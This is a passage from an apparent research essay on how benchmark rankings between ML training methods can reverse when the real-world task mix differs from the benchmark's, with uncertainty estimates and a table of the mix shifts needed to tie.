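Dividing the number of changed winners by the number of comparisons doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often the winner changes. On SWE-bench, one of the six resolved pairs was target-sensitive, or about 17 per cent. Even if the six pairs were independent, the 95 per cent interval for that rate would run from 0.4 to 64 per cent. They aren't independent, because the full set of 45 pairs comes from ten agents, and one agent with an unusual profile affects nine pairs.

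The rate also depends on which pairs are compared. The top ten entries on a leaderboard have similar scores because only the best were selected, so pairs among them are harder to tell apart and change order more easily than pairs chosen at random. The 15 models in PromptEval are spread more widely, which makes their order more stable. A developer choosing between two refined versions of the same method is in a situation more like comparing top leaderboard entries.

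Researchers also choose which categories to report. Those studying the side effects of training have good reason to look for a context where it does harm, as *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* did, and a finding of harm is more likely to attract attention than one of no change. The count leaves out studies that publish only an average, even if their category scores would have shown different winners.

Finally, how often the winner changes depends on which mixes are considered. Hait tested three similar mixes, while Huang usually tested one alternative to the published weights. The finding that about a quarter of all-task winners could lose on pooled AUROC came from a search over every possible mix, so it isn't comparable with either. A useful estimate of how often deployment changes the winner would need a representative sample of pairs of methods, each with category scores and a record of the mix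 its users later brought. None of these studies has a record of users' later mix.

### How far the mix would have to move

The size of the change in task mix needed to reverse a result is easier to establish. The table shows how much weight must move from one category to the other for the two methods to tie.

| Comparison | Starting mix | Mix at the tie | Weight moved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
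| SGRPO and SFT | 50% GSM8K | 11% GSM8K | 39 |
| SGRPO and SFT | 21% GSM8K | 11% GSM8K | 10 |
| Llama before and after DPO | 50% ambiguous | 59% ambiguous | 9 |
| Mistral before and after DPO | 50% ambiguous | 70% ambiguous | 20 |
| Qwen before and after DPO | 50% ambiguous | 78% ambiguous | 28 |

The three DPO rows are for questions about physical appearance. In the invented example, A's lead on the benchmark mix disappears when 15 points of the mix move from chat to coding.

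Real products can differ by this much. In Rahman and colleagues' GitHub data, the share of bug fixes was 20 percentage points higher for Copilot than for Codex. That difference would be enough to reverse the invented result and the Llama result, and about enough to reverse the Mistral result. It would not be enough to reverse the result for Qwen, or for SGRPO and SFT starting from equal weights.

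The GitHub figures compare two products over the same period, so they don't show how quickly one product's mix changes. A product's mix could stay nearly the same for a year, or change abruptly when the product gains a large customer. The GitHub figures also cover types of coding work, and the mix of those types may vary more or less than the share of questions that lack the information needed to answer them. BBQ is split evenly between its two contexts by design, and the split in users' questions could be far from even in either direction.

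The trained Llama's lead on physical appearance grows if users ask a smaller share of ambiguous questions than BBQ contains. If 30 per cent of their questions were ambiguous, the lead would be about 9.9 points, more than three times its lead on the benchmark.
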